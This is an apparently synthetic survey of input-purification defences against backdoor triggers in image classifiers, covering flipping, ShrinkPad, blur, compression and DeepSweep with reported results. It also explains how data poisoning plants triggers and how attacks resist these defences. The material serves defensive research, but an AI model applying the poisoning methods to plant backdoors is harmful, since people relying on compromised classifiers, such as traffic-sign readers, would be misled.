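# Purifying input images to disable backdoor triggers in image classifiers

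## Image backdoors and the idea of cleaning the input

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a deep neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "stop sign", "deer" or an employee's name. Engineers train the network by feeding it many labelled examples and adjusting its parameters, the millions of numbers inside it, until its answers match the labels. Anyone who can tamper with the examples can therefore change how the network classifies pictures. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that stays hidden until an input contains a particular change, called the trigger. The classifier then returns a label that the attacker chose in advance. Input purification is a family of defences that keep the suspect classifier and modify each picture before classification, so that any trigger stops working and the classifier returns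 the correct label.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration in *BadNets*. They copied training photographs of US stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the copies, and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. A network trained on the originals and the altered copies classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

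That gap of 0.7 points makes backdoors hard to notice, because a buyer usually checks a model by measuring its accuracy on trigger-free images held back from training. The buyer may have paid someone else to train the model or downloaded it ready-made, and retraining it for a new task may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

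An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an insider who adds a few pictures to a company's face-recognition data and knows nothing about the model or the other pictures. With the same purple sunglasses pasted onto 57 faces among roughly 600,000 training images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

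### How poisoned data plants the backdoor

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, describe the making of a poisoned image as stamping, with one formula:

x_p = (1 − a)x + a·t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ from pixel to pixel. The original pixel is unchanged where a is 0, replaced by the trigger where a is 1, and mixed with the trigger for values in between. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100 and the trigger pixel is white, with brightness 255, the result is 131 when a is 0.2, a change that is easy to miss by eye, and 255 when a is 1.

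The attacker gives every stamped image the target label and adds it to the clean examples. Training then runs as usual, minimising the average error over both sets. The network can get that error low only by learning both to recognise objects when the trigger is absent and to output the target label when it is present. Gu and colleagues looked for traces of this inside their networks. A small classifier of handwritten digits had first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger, and the traffic-sign network had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

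### Kinds of trigger

A patch trigger sets a to 1 in a small region and to 0 everywhere else. The yellow square is a patch trigger, and the standard one in experiments is a 3×3 white square in the corner of a tiny photograph.

A blended trigger is a pattern mixed into the whole image at a low weight. Chen and colleagues mixed a faint picture of Hello Kitty into photographs of faces, and found that 115 poisoned images could be enough for a success rate above 80% with triggers of this kind. Success rose with the weight, so an attacker can poison the data with a pattern too faint for an inspector to notice and use a stronger one in the attack. Researchers also apply the name to other triggers. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* uses "Blended Attack" for a 3×3 square mixed in at 20%, which looks like a translucent patch, while *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) spreads noise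 over the entire picture at the same weight. A defence that handles the small square may well fail on the noise.

The stamping formula does not cover a warping trigger, which adds nothing to the picture and only shifts its pixels. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) drew random shifts at the points of a 4×4 grid, interpolated between them to get a smooth distortion of the full image, and applied the same distortion to every image they poisoned. At first their networks learned pixel-level side effects of the warping instead of the warp itself. They fixed this by adding training images with other random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp predicted the target label. People asked to tell altered pictures from clean ones were wrong on 28% of the pictures in the WaNet test, and on less than 8% with any of four older kinds of trigger.

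All these attacks put the same pattern or distortion in every poisoned image, whereas a sample-specific trigger differs from image to image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, trained an encoder network to hide a short string, such as the name of the target label, in a photograph as faint noise. The noise depends on both the photograph and the string, and the formal definition requires that no two images share a trigger. Many defences look for a single pattern that turns any image into the target class, but this attack doesn't use one.

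A semantic trigger is part of the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), which concerns models that many participants train jointly, used green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of vertically striped walls. The CIFAR image collection happened to contain 30, 21 and 12 such pictures. The attacker need not edit anything at the moment of attack, since a photograph of a green car will do. More recently, *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes the use of an image-editing model to make a person in a photograph appear to wear black sunglasses. These triggers are awkward for any purifier, because sunglasses are legitimate content and a method that faithfully preserves the scene will preserve them too. (Yu and colleagues also test a trigger that they name "Semantic Blended". It is a faint cartoon mixed over the image, and so a blended trigger in the sense used here.)

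### Rewriting the picture instead of refusing it

A purifier T is any procedure that turns an image into another image before classification. If f is the suspect model, the user relies on f(T(x)) instead of f(x). This can work because the network learned to tie the target label to the trigger as it looked in the poisoned images. In *BackdoorBox*, a software toolbox of attacks and defences, Li, Ya and colleagues (2023) motivate this whole family of defences on the grounds that a trigger that differs from the one used for poisoning may lose its effect. T therefore has to alter the trigger enough to disable it, but does not have to erase it completely.

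The defender does not know which images carry a trigger or what it looks like. Most purifiers therefore run on every image, including the clean ones, and must disrupt an unknown pattern without damaging the rest of the image. According to *ODPure* (2026), methods with a fixed strength, such as a set amount of blur, are either too weak to disable the backdoor or strong enough to destroy important edges and textures.

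Another defense is to detect suspicious images and withhold the prediction for them. STRIP, for example, superimposes other pictures on the image and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, a sign that something other than the visible object is determining the prediction. Detection can prevent a wrong label, but it does not recover the right one. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, pursue the harder goal of recovering the true label of every test image, with or without a trigger. This matters for a car approaching a stop sign with a Post-it on it, because withholding the prediction leaves the car without the information that it should stop and lets anyone with Post-its disable the sign reader. Some methods purify only the images that a detector flags. This avoids altering clean images, but leaves in place any trigger that the detector misses.

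### What the defender has to work with

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) sorts defenders by how much access they have. A white-box defender has the model's parameters and possibly its training data. A grey-box defender has less, such as part of the parameters, a set of validation images or a substitute model. A black-box defender can only send inputs and read the outputs.

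A defender who has the model's parameters and some trusted clean images can try to repair the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further) or by pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean images. A defender who controls training can try to prevent the backdoor from forming. A customer of a cloud service can do neither. The provider withholds the parameters to protect privacy or intellectual property, and the customer only sends an image and receives an answer. Sun and colleagues assume that this answer is just a label, without probabilities. The customer may also have no images known to be clean. The remaining option is to modify the image before sending it.

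"Black-box" describes only the defender's access to the model, and methods with that label differ in the data they require. *BackdoorBox* lists a defence based on an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) as black-box, although the defender needs images to train the autoencoder. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use a stricter version that allows no clean samples. Even under strict rules, most recent purifiers rely on large public models. Sun and colleagues use one that fills in masked parts of images. Yu and colleagues use one that tags image content, and they state that they trust it to be free of backdoors. That trust is reasonable for a widely used model, but Gu and colleagues expected downloading a ready-made model to be one of the two routes by which backdoors arrive.

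### The image collections

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets.

- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs, 32×32 pixels, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 images for training.
- GTSRB holds German traffic signs in 43 classes, about 39,000 of them for training, which researchers usually shrink to 32×32 pixels.
- Imagenette is a ten-class selection from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and Yu and colleagues use it at 256×256 pixels.
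- Other ImageNet subsets vary by paper: Sun and colleagues use 10, 50 and 100 classes, and the work on sample-specific triggers used 200 classes with 100,000 training images.

### Three numbers and how to read them

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free images x for which f(T(x)), the model's prediction after purification, matches the true label. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's target label. Poisoned accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered images that receive their true label; some papers call this backdoor accuracy (BA). A good purifier keeps CA high, brings ASR close to zero and raises PA towards CA.

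Chen and colleagues judged their attacks mainly by ASR and accuracy on clean images, which are enough to evaluate an attack. Evaluating a defence also requires PA, because the model may stop giving an image the target label but still misclassify it. For example, if a purifier turned every image the same solid grey, the model would give them all the same label. Unless that label happened to be the target, ASR would be zero even though the defence was useless.

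A defense can bring ASR close to zero and still leave most triggered images misclassified. In a 2026 test by Yu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger, ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the border, cut ASR from 100% to 0.56%. But PA was only 36.85%, so more than three in five triggered images still got a wrong label. Part of the reason is that shrinking and padding also hurt accuracy on clean images, lowering CA from 87.96% to 59.14%. The trigger accounts for the further 22-point gap between CA and PA. The leftover pattern no longer pointed to the target label, but it still seems to have interfered with recognition. The method that Yu and colleagues proposed had about twice the ASR, at 1.17%, but a PA of 82.84%, so ranking the two by ASR alone would favor the worse defense.

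Differences of that size in ASR mean little in any case, because ASR rarely reaches zero even when the backdoor is completely disabled. Classifiers make ordinary mistakes, and some misclassified images get the target label by chance. If a ten-class model is right 88% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would assign the target label to about 1.3% of the images from other classes without any trigger.

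PA also has a floor, which depends on which images researchers count. If the target label is "deer" and the test includes triggered pictures of real deer, the backdoored model labels those correctly by accident. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so an undefended model under a perfect attack has a PA of 10%, which Yu and colleagues report for three of their five triggers. On GTSRB, where classes differ in size, their undefended figure is 5.70%. Li and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, define ASR only over images whose true label is not the target. Sun and colleagues evidently leave the target class out of PA too, since their undefended models score about 1% on CIFAR-10. A PA of 10% in one paper and 1% in another can therefore mean the same total failure. This gap shrinks as purification improves, because a model that recognises most triggered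 images will recognise most of the deer too.

### Five views of how to purify

Researchers disagree about what T should be. The proposal that needs the least computation is to flip, shrink, blur or compress every picture. If this lowers clean accuracy too much, a defender with access to the model can adapt it to transformed pictures. Some researchers train a separate network to reconstruct each image without the trigger. Another approach is to search for the region that holds the trigger, mask it and restore only that part. Several groups instead regenerate the whole picture with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step.

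## The case for simple transformations: flipping, shrinking, blurring and compression

Backdoor researchers borrowed simple image transformations from work on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters at test time to fool a model with no backdoor. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed JPEG compression before classification, *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reduced the number of colours, and *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested both alongside cropping and rescaling. Researchers hoped these transformations would disrupt the attacker's finely tuned changes. A backdoor trigger needs no fine tuning, but the network learned it in only one form and one place, so it may not respond to a trigger that has been altered or moved.

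In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li and colleagues tested how much an attack depends on the trigger's location and appearance. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. At test time, moving the square by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%. They then put the square back in its corner and changed the brightness of its grey pixels from the original 128. Darker pixels weakened the attack sharply, but brighter ones made no difference, so the networks' response to brightness looked more like a threshold than an exact match. They did not claim a general rule about appearance, because a trigger can change in too many ways.

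The training helps explain why position matters so much. Before stamping the trigger, they padded each picture by four pixels and cropped it at random back to 32×32, a standard way to make a classifier tolerate off-centre objects. The network therefore trained on objects in many positions but on the trigger square in only one. Most attack code also adds the trigger after all such changes, according to Li and colleagues in *BackdoorBox*.

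### Flipping and ShrinkPad

Since the trigger could be anywhere, the defender has to move everything. The simplest way is to mirror the picture left to right, which sends a trigger in the right corner to the left one. ShrinkPad, the other method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, has three steps:

1. Shrink the picture by a few pixels with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones.
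2. Place the smaller picture at a random position inside a frame of the original size.
3. Fill the rest of the frame with black.

Shrinking a 32×32 picture to 28×28 leaves four spare columns and four spare rows. Zero to four of the columns can go on the left and zero to four of the rows on top, so the smaller picture has 5 × 5 = 25 possible positions. A trigger in the bottom right corner returns to its corner in only one of them, with all the spare columns on the left and all the spare rows on top. In 21 of the 25 positions, it ends up at least two pixels away in some direction, about the distance at which the attack lost half its effectiveness. Even when the trigger returns to its corner, it has changed, because shrinking reduces a square three pixels wide to about 2.6 and mixes its edges with the picture around it.

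The original results on the VGG-19 network were as follows, with all figures showing ASR in percent.

| Trigger | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid 3×3 square (BadNets) | 100 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| The same square at 20% opacity | 100 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Symmetric pattern (label-consistent attack) | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |

For the solid square, CA fell from 91.9% to 91.0% with flipping and to 87.6% with the four-pixel ShrinkPad. If the square had worked every time it landed back in its corner, ASR would have been at least 4%, so the measured 1.6% suggests that the resampling also helps disable the trigger. Shrinking by only two pixels leaves nine possible positions, most of them close to the original, and many more attacks succeed.

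Flipping had no effect on the label-consistent attack, which adds its trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so that no label looks wrong. The trigger is symmetric, so it looks the same when flipped. Attackers can easily make a trigger symmetric, which makes flipping alone a poor defense against an attacker who expects it.

Li and colleagues reported no PA and gave only indirect evidence that ShrinkPad restored the true labels, without counting how often it did. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the prediction centred on the trigger before ShrinkPad and on the object afterwards. They also identified the internal channels that mattered most for 100 clean pictures, and found that the model used much the same channels for triggered pictures after ShrinkPad.

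The best argument for these methods is that they require little from the defender. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a short workshop version of the same work, recommends transformations as the first choice for anyone with only black-box access to a model, because flipping or shrinking a picture requires neither clean images nor knowledge of which attack to expect. Of the ten defences in *BackdoorBox*, ShrinkPad is the only one that requires only black-box access. In the original comparison, competing methods took between about 400 seconds (fine-pruning) and 30,000 seconds (Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger) to prepare a defence for VGG-19. Flipping and ShrinkPad needed no preparation, and moving the pixels of a small picture takes milliseconds at most.

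Later retests of ShrinkPad found that it reduced clean accuracy much more and let many more attacks through than originally reported. An attacker who expects ShrinkPad can also train the backdoor on randomly transformed triggers, as in the PhysicalBA attack.

### Blur

Blurring changes a trigger's appearance but not its position. It replaces each pixel with an average of itself and its neighbours, so it alters fine patterns more than coarse ones. With a 3×3 averaging window, a checkerboard of single black (0) and white (255) pixels fades to nearly even grey. Every window inside the board holds five pixels of one colour and four of the other, so the averages alternate between 113 and 142. The centre of a solid white 3×3 square stays at 255 because all its neighbours are white, and a larger square keeps more of its pixels unchanged.

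Sun and colleagues, who used blur as a baseline, report results that follow this pattern. Their version of the label-consistent attack put checkerboards in the four corners of CIFAR-10 pictures. A weak blur cut ASR from 99.5% to 0.7%, with a PA of 92.3%, although flipping had not worked against the same attack. Against coloured curves that differ from picture to picture, the weak blur left ASR at 63.7%. A strong blur reduced it to 8.4%, but PA reached only 53.1%.

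On the small images of CIFAR-10, the strong blur lowered CA from 93.3% to 63.6% in the tests with patch triggers. Blurring lowers CA less on larger photographs, but it also disables fewer of the triggers on them. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, the strong blur lowered CA by about six points and 33.1% of attacks still succeeded. On the ten-class subset, 60.9% succeeded.

Transformations lower clean accuracy (CA) partly because the classifier was trained on sharp images. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* reported far better results for every transformation when the network had been trained on images transformed in the same way, and DeepSweep later adapted backdoored models for a similar reason. A customer of a cloud service can't retrain or adapt the model.

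Triggers that are real objects are even harder to blur away. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face-recognition models whose triggers were objects people wore in front of the camera. The experimenters blurred, compressed or added noise to the test photographs only. Sunglasses and bandanas still set off the backdoor at levels of distortion that noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. With some smaller objects, accuracy and attack success rate fell together. In both cases, no level of distortion disabled the trigger without also making the model worse at recognizing faces.

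### Compression

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the strength of each wave, most coarsely for the fine ones because people hardly notice them. It usually also stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Compression should therefore badly damage a trigger made of fine detail but preserve one with broad shapes.

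In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this on ordinary backdoored models before building an attack that withstands compression. They used three triggers: random noise, the word "TEST" as a logo, and a TrojanNN pattern, which an attacker computes from the network itself to strongly excite chosen neurons. They compressed triggered test images with JPEG, JPEG 2000 and WebP at moderate quality. The figures are again ASR in percent.

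| Pictures and trigger | Uncompressed | JPEG | JPEG 2000 | WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 100 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 99.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10, TrojanNN | 100 | 54.7 | 79.8 | 75.4 |
| Faces, noise | 100 | 11.5 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| Faces, logo | 99.8 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Faces, TrojanNN | 99.8 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 96.3 |

Compression brought the ASR below 10% only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, although the paper's abstract claims this result for common backdoors. The trigger's appearance affects the ASR after compression far more than the choice of format does. Image size also matters. JPEG eliminated almost half of the TrojanNN pattern's successes on 32×32 images but hardly any on 224×224 face images, probably because a trigger of the same proportions covers many more pixels in a larger image, so less of it is fine detail. Xue and colleagues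 did not report PA, or the accuracy of their models on compressed clean images, so the loss of accuracy that came with these reductions is unknown.

More recent attacks use triggers that people cannot see, but hiding a trigger this way often makes it fragile. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after passing all the pictures through JPEG 2000. FTrojan, which makes faint changes to frequency components across the whole picture, reached an ASR of only 12.4%. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours, reached 48.3%. WaNet, which warps the picture smoothly, held up best at 75.1%, as one would expect of that kind of trigger.

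These numbers do not measure purification directly, because the compression also affected the training images. A low ASR may therefore mean that the backdoor never formed properly. A separate test was closer to what a purifier does. It removed the fine waves only from triggered test images, and ASR again fell a good deal. With a compression method based on a neural network, WaNet's ASR was 77.6% on ResNet-18 but 16.7% on MobileNetV2, so we can't assume that warping triggers are immune to compression.

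### Fewer colours, shifted colours and added noise

Colour-depth reduction rounds every brightness value to one of a small number of levels. *Feature Squeezing* scales values to between 0 and 1, multiplies them by 2^i − 1, where i is the number of bits to keep, and rounds to whole numbers before scaling back. Three bits leave eight levels, about 36 units apart on the 0–255 brightness scale. If a faint trigger raises a pixel from 100 to 105, rounding removes the change, because both values become 109. But if a trigger raises the pixel from 100 to 131, the new value rounds to 146, and the difference grows from 31 to about 36. Solid black and white pixels do not change.

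This suggests that the method can remove only very faint triggers, and not reliably. The measurements are discouraging, though they come from models that output pictures instead of labels. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) reports that the attack stayed highly effective as the colour depth of the inputs fell. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023), reducing colour depth was the only form of preprocessing that did not weaken the attack. *BadSR* (2025) reduced the colour depth of the training pictures instead, and ASR still stayed at 70% or more. In classifiers, reducing the colour depth of every picture could also make clean pictures look triggered, because BppAttack uses reduced colour depth as its trigger.

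Shifting colours does little to disable triggers. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li and colleagues randomly varied hue, contrast, brightness and saturation on a ResNet-34, and ASR never fell below 92.6% across all settings and all three attacks in the table above. They also found that darker triggers are less effective, but that experiment darkened only the trigger. Darkening the whole image preserves most of the contrast between the trigger and its surroundings.

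Adding noise gave the worst trade-off between CA and ASR of all the transformations. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 (on the scale of 0 to 255) reduced CA on the BadNets model from 94.1% to 79.8%, and a standard deviation of 20 reduced it to 36.4%. ASR stayed at 100% throughout. Even the square at 20% opacity kept an ASR of 99.5% at the highest noise level. Noise hides the texture of a deer or a truck well before it hides a compact block of pixels that always looks the same. It might work better against triggers as faint as the noise itself, but adding noise alone mostly harms the classifier.

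### Voting over several copies

ShrinkPad places the picture at random, so a defender could run it several times and take the most common label. Researchers have tried similar methods against adversarial examples. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) combines predictions over crops and flips of one picture and reports better robustness. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019) uses 50 to 100 randomly transformed copies of each picture and found that a simple majority vote discards useful information. With one of its transformations, voting classified 81.9% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 88.7% for a second classifier that used the full distribution of predictions.

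Voting helps against a backdoor when the transformation already defeats the trigger more than half the time, and makes matters worse otherwise. For a rough estimate, suppose that each of five copies sets off the backdoor independently with the probability in the ShrinkPad table. At two pixels of shrinkage, the solid square succeeds 22.7% of the time on a single copy and would win at least three of the five votes about 8% of the time. The symmetric trigger succeeds 67.1% of the time on a single copy and would win the vote about 80% of the time. In practice the copies are not independent, because some pictures are easier to hijack than others, so both effects would be smaller. Voting also multiplies the number of queries, which raises the bill for a customer who pays per query.

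Some defences use votes over many noisy copies, called randomised smoothing, to prove that no trigger below a certain strength can change the result. Li and colleagues in *BackdoorBox* judge such certified defences to be weak and slow in practice, because real attacks violate the proofs' assumptions.

### Whole-image triggers

Flipping and shrinking can disable a trigger that covers the whole picture, even though they cannot move it out of place as they can a corner square. Li and colleagues used a universal adversarial perturbation as a trigger, a noise-like pattern computed to mislead a network on almost any picture. On VGG-19, flipping cut its ASR from 100% to 3.6%, and the four-pixel ShrinkPad cut it to 12.4%. A fine pattern no longer lines up with the original after a shift of even one pixel, but a smooth pattern looks much the same after such a shift, and also after blurring or compression.

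Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, compared ten transformations on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and five attacks. Shrinking the picture to half size and enlarging it again lowered ASR the most on average, followed by blurring and then sharpening. They then built a purifier that shrinks the picture by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, a model that fills in the kind of detail natural photographs have. The purifier is still fast, taking roughly 0.02 seconds per picture for several of the attacks, but unlike ShrinkPad it needs a pretrained network.

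In a test on 1,000 pictures per attack, the resizing step alone cut ASR to 4.0% for a 6×6 patch and 6.6% for WaNet, with a PA of 91.9% and 87.8%. WaNet's smooth warp had mostly withstood compression on the same type of network, but it did not withstand resizing. Resizing failed against two whole-image triggers. SIG, which overlays a regular wave of light and dark stripes, kept an ASR of 95.3%, and LF, a smooth pattern designed to avoid fine detail, kept 94.4%. In both cases, fewer than one in twelve triggered pictures got its true label back. Halving a picture's width and height preserves any wave longer than about four of the original pixels, so broad stripes and gentle gradients survive along with the outlines of the objects.

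Miah and Bi add a second step for images whose label does not change after resizing. It removes one frequency band at a time and queries the model after each removal to see whether the label changes. Used alone, this filter cut ASR to 3.2% for SIG and 21.1% for LF, with PA at 63.2% and 68.9% respectively. It did not work against the patch and warp attacks, which each kept an ASR of 98.2%. Combining resizing with the filter worked against most attacks, but did worse on SIG than the filter alone, with an ASR of 22.6% and a PA of 48.4%.

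## The case for adapting the model to transformed images

Transformations strong enough to disable a trigger also tend to confuse the classifier. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that shrinking CIFAR-10 images further with ShrinkPad lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. *DEEPSWEEP* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to ease this conflict for a defender who has the model. The defender fine-tunes the model on transformed clean images, so that it learns to recognise distorted objects, and then transforms every incoming image before classification. Fine-tuning also shifts the model's boundaries between classes, which may weaken the backdoor itself.

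Training on altered copies of images is called data augmentation. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a related defence that applies strong augmentation during the original training to stop poisoned images from planting a backdoor. DeepSweep works on a model that already has a backdoor. It transforms images with fixed formulas, some with random settings, and does not train a network to redraw them.

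### Searching 71 transformations

Qiu and colleagues collected eight backdoored models and 71 image transformations, including flips, crops, compression, blur and artificial rain. They used three of the models to search for a defence and kept the other five to test it. One of the three had learned to respond to a watermark across photographs from PubFig, a collection of 83 celebrities' faces. The other two were trained on CIFAR-10, one with the "L2" trigger, an invisible perturbation, and the other with the "L0" trigger, a visible pattern in the bottom right corner.

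The search has four steps:

1. Apply each transformation to 200 clean and 200 triggered images per model, and keep it only if clean accuracy stays above 70% on all three models.
2. Rank the remaining transformations by average ASR and take the six with the lowest.
3. Apply all six to 10,000 clean images and fine-tune each model on the results for five epochs, or passes through the data.
4. Test every combination of the six on the triggered images, and use the one with the lowest average ASR at inference.

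No single transformation was enough to disable the triggers. The best, a random affine transformation, left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 58.3% on the original models, and 87.0% for the watermark. The sixth on the list left 89.2%.

The 70% threshold seems inconsistent with the reasoning behind the method. The search applies it before fine-tuning and so rejects any transformation that makes the model classify images poorly at that stage, even though fine-tuning is meant to adapt the model to the transformation. A harsher transformation might have worked better after fine-tuning.

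### What the chosen steps do to a trigger

The winning combination has two median filters and the affine transformation. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a window around it, here 5×5 pixels. A white 3×3 square fills at most 9 of the 25 places in any window, so on a darker background the filter erases it, whereas a blur would leave a grey smudge. A white 5×5 square surrounded by darker pixels loses 12 of its 25 pixels, which are the four corners and the two edge pixels beside each corner.

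The defence applies the second filter to a copy of the picture shrunk to 80% of its width and height, then enlarges the result. At the smaller size, the 13 surviving pixels cover an area of about eight pixels, which is less than half the filter's window, so the filter should remove them. Watermark strokes up to two pixels wide disappear in the same way, but wider ones can survive.

Before the first filter, DeepSweep also brightens the picture with a gamma curve, which raises a brightness of 50 to 96 but 200 only to 220. Qiu and colleagues argue that this helps the filter smooth the image. That explanation is doubtful, because the filter takes a median and the curve preserves the order of the values. Apart from rounding, the filter picks the same pixel with or without the curve, so any benefit probably comes from the change in brightness.

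The affine transformation randomly shifts the picture by up to 16% of its width and height, rotates it by up to 4 degrees and rescales it by up to 16%. On a 32-pixel image, the shift can reach five pixels, and about 85% of the time it is at least two pixels horizontally or vertically. This step can therefore move a trigger out of place even if the filters leave it intact.

The fine-tuning images go through three more transformations: a lens-like distortion, another median filter and an operation much like ShrinkPad. The model therefore trains on images more distorted than those it will classify.

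### Testing the two stages separately

Qiu and colleagues compared the full defence with its parts on the three search attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Treatment | Watermark (PubFig), CA | ASR | L2, CA | ASR | L0, CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0 | 100 | 90.0 | 98.5 | 89.5 | 99.0 |
| Six transformations at inference, original model | 40.0 | 36.0 | 61.0 | 42.0 | 64.5 | 13.5 |
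| Fine-tuning only | 90.0 | 0 | 78.5 | 39.0 | 80.0 | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuning, six transformations at inference | 84.0 | 1.0 | 79.0 | 20.5 | 80.5 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning, three transformations at inference | 91.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 18.0 | 82.5 | 8.0 |

The watermark results are the strongest evidence for adapting the model. Transforming the inputs alone gave a clean accuracy of 40% and let 36% of attacks through, while the full defence had a clean accuracy of 91% and let 1% through. Part of that gap arises because the full defence used three transformations at inference instead of six. With all six, fine-tuning still raised clean accuracy from 40% to 84%.

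Fine-tuning alone looks sufficient against the watermark, but it left ASR at 100% for a square trigger on the same faces. The full defence cut that to 1.5%. Against the invisible L2 trigger, either stage alone left an ASR of about 40%, and using both roughly halved it.

The experiment does not isolate the benefit of fine-tuning on *transformed* images, because Qiu and colleagues did not compare their model with one fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary clean images and given the same transformations at inference. They also did not try the lighter three-step policy on the original model.

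### Results on eight attacks

Averaged over all eight attacks, DeepSweep lowered ASR from 95.4% to 5.3% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. ShrinkPad had almost the same clean accuracy as DeepSweep, 83.7%, but left an ASR of 50.2%. Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 38.9% even after the experimenters supplied the target labels it had failed to find. Flipping left 41.7%, and on traffic signs it cut accuracy from 96.0% to 53.5%, presumably because many signs change their meaning or become unfamiliar when mirrored.

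ShrinkPad's average ASR combines very different results for different triggers. On the four attacks with a plain or coloured square, its ASR averaged 7.5%, compared with 2.8% for DeepSweep. On the other four, it averaged 92.9%, compared with 7.9%. For the square on PubFig faces, both defences reached 1.5%, and ShrinkPad kept more accuracy (94.0% compared with 87.0%). Adapting the model therefore adds little against squares but helps much more against watermarks and perturbations, including the L0 pattern, which ShrinkPad hardly affected even though the pattern sits in a corner.

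The five attacks outside the search had an average ASR of 3.1% after the defence, lower than the 9.0% for the three inside it, so the policy was not simply tuned to its own test cases. But the five were not very new, since four used squares and the other used a watermark similar to the one in the search.

Each figure for a single attack comes from only 200 images, so an accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about ±5 points. The difference between ASRs of 20.5% and 18.0% in the table is five images. Qiu and colleagues also reported no PA, only maps of the regions that influenced the model's output, which were on the face instead of the trigger after the defence.

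### What the defender must have and know

DeepSweep loses the main advantage of simple transformations because its fine-tuning requires the model's parameters and 10,000 clean images. That is a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and almost as many images as the 11,070 in the PubFig training set. A defender with that much trusted data could consider training a new face classifier, although five epochs of fine-tuning require far less computation than the 200 epochs used to train the original models.

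Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, object that DeepSweep assumes the defender knows the triggers. This is a fair criticism of the search, which needs some attacks of the relevant kind because it measures ASR on triggered examples, but it is too strong for the finished defence, which handled five attacks not used in the search. If the defence fails on a new attack, the suggested remedy is to add that attack to the search set and run the search again.

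Qiu and colleagues exclude semantic triggers and did not test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence. They expect the random transformations to make such an attack difficult, and suggest choosing at random among several policies to make it harder. In *SoK*, a review of 183 defence papers, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that researchers almost never test adaptive attacks.

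### Triggers outside the search

Later attacks use changes that DeepSweep's chosen steps preserve. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with DeepSweep, shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount. It reports that DeepSweep and similar defences easily disable many stealthy triggers, but that the colour shift is more resilient. A median filter preserves the shift because raising every value in a window by ten also raises the median by ten, and moving or rotating the image preserves it too. DeepSweep's library contains transformations that alter colours, but the search that chose the steps did not include a colour trigger.

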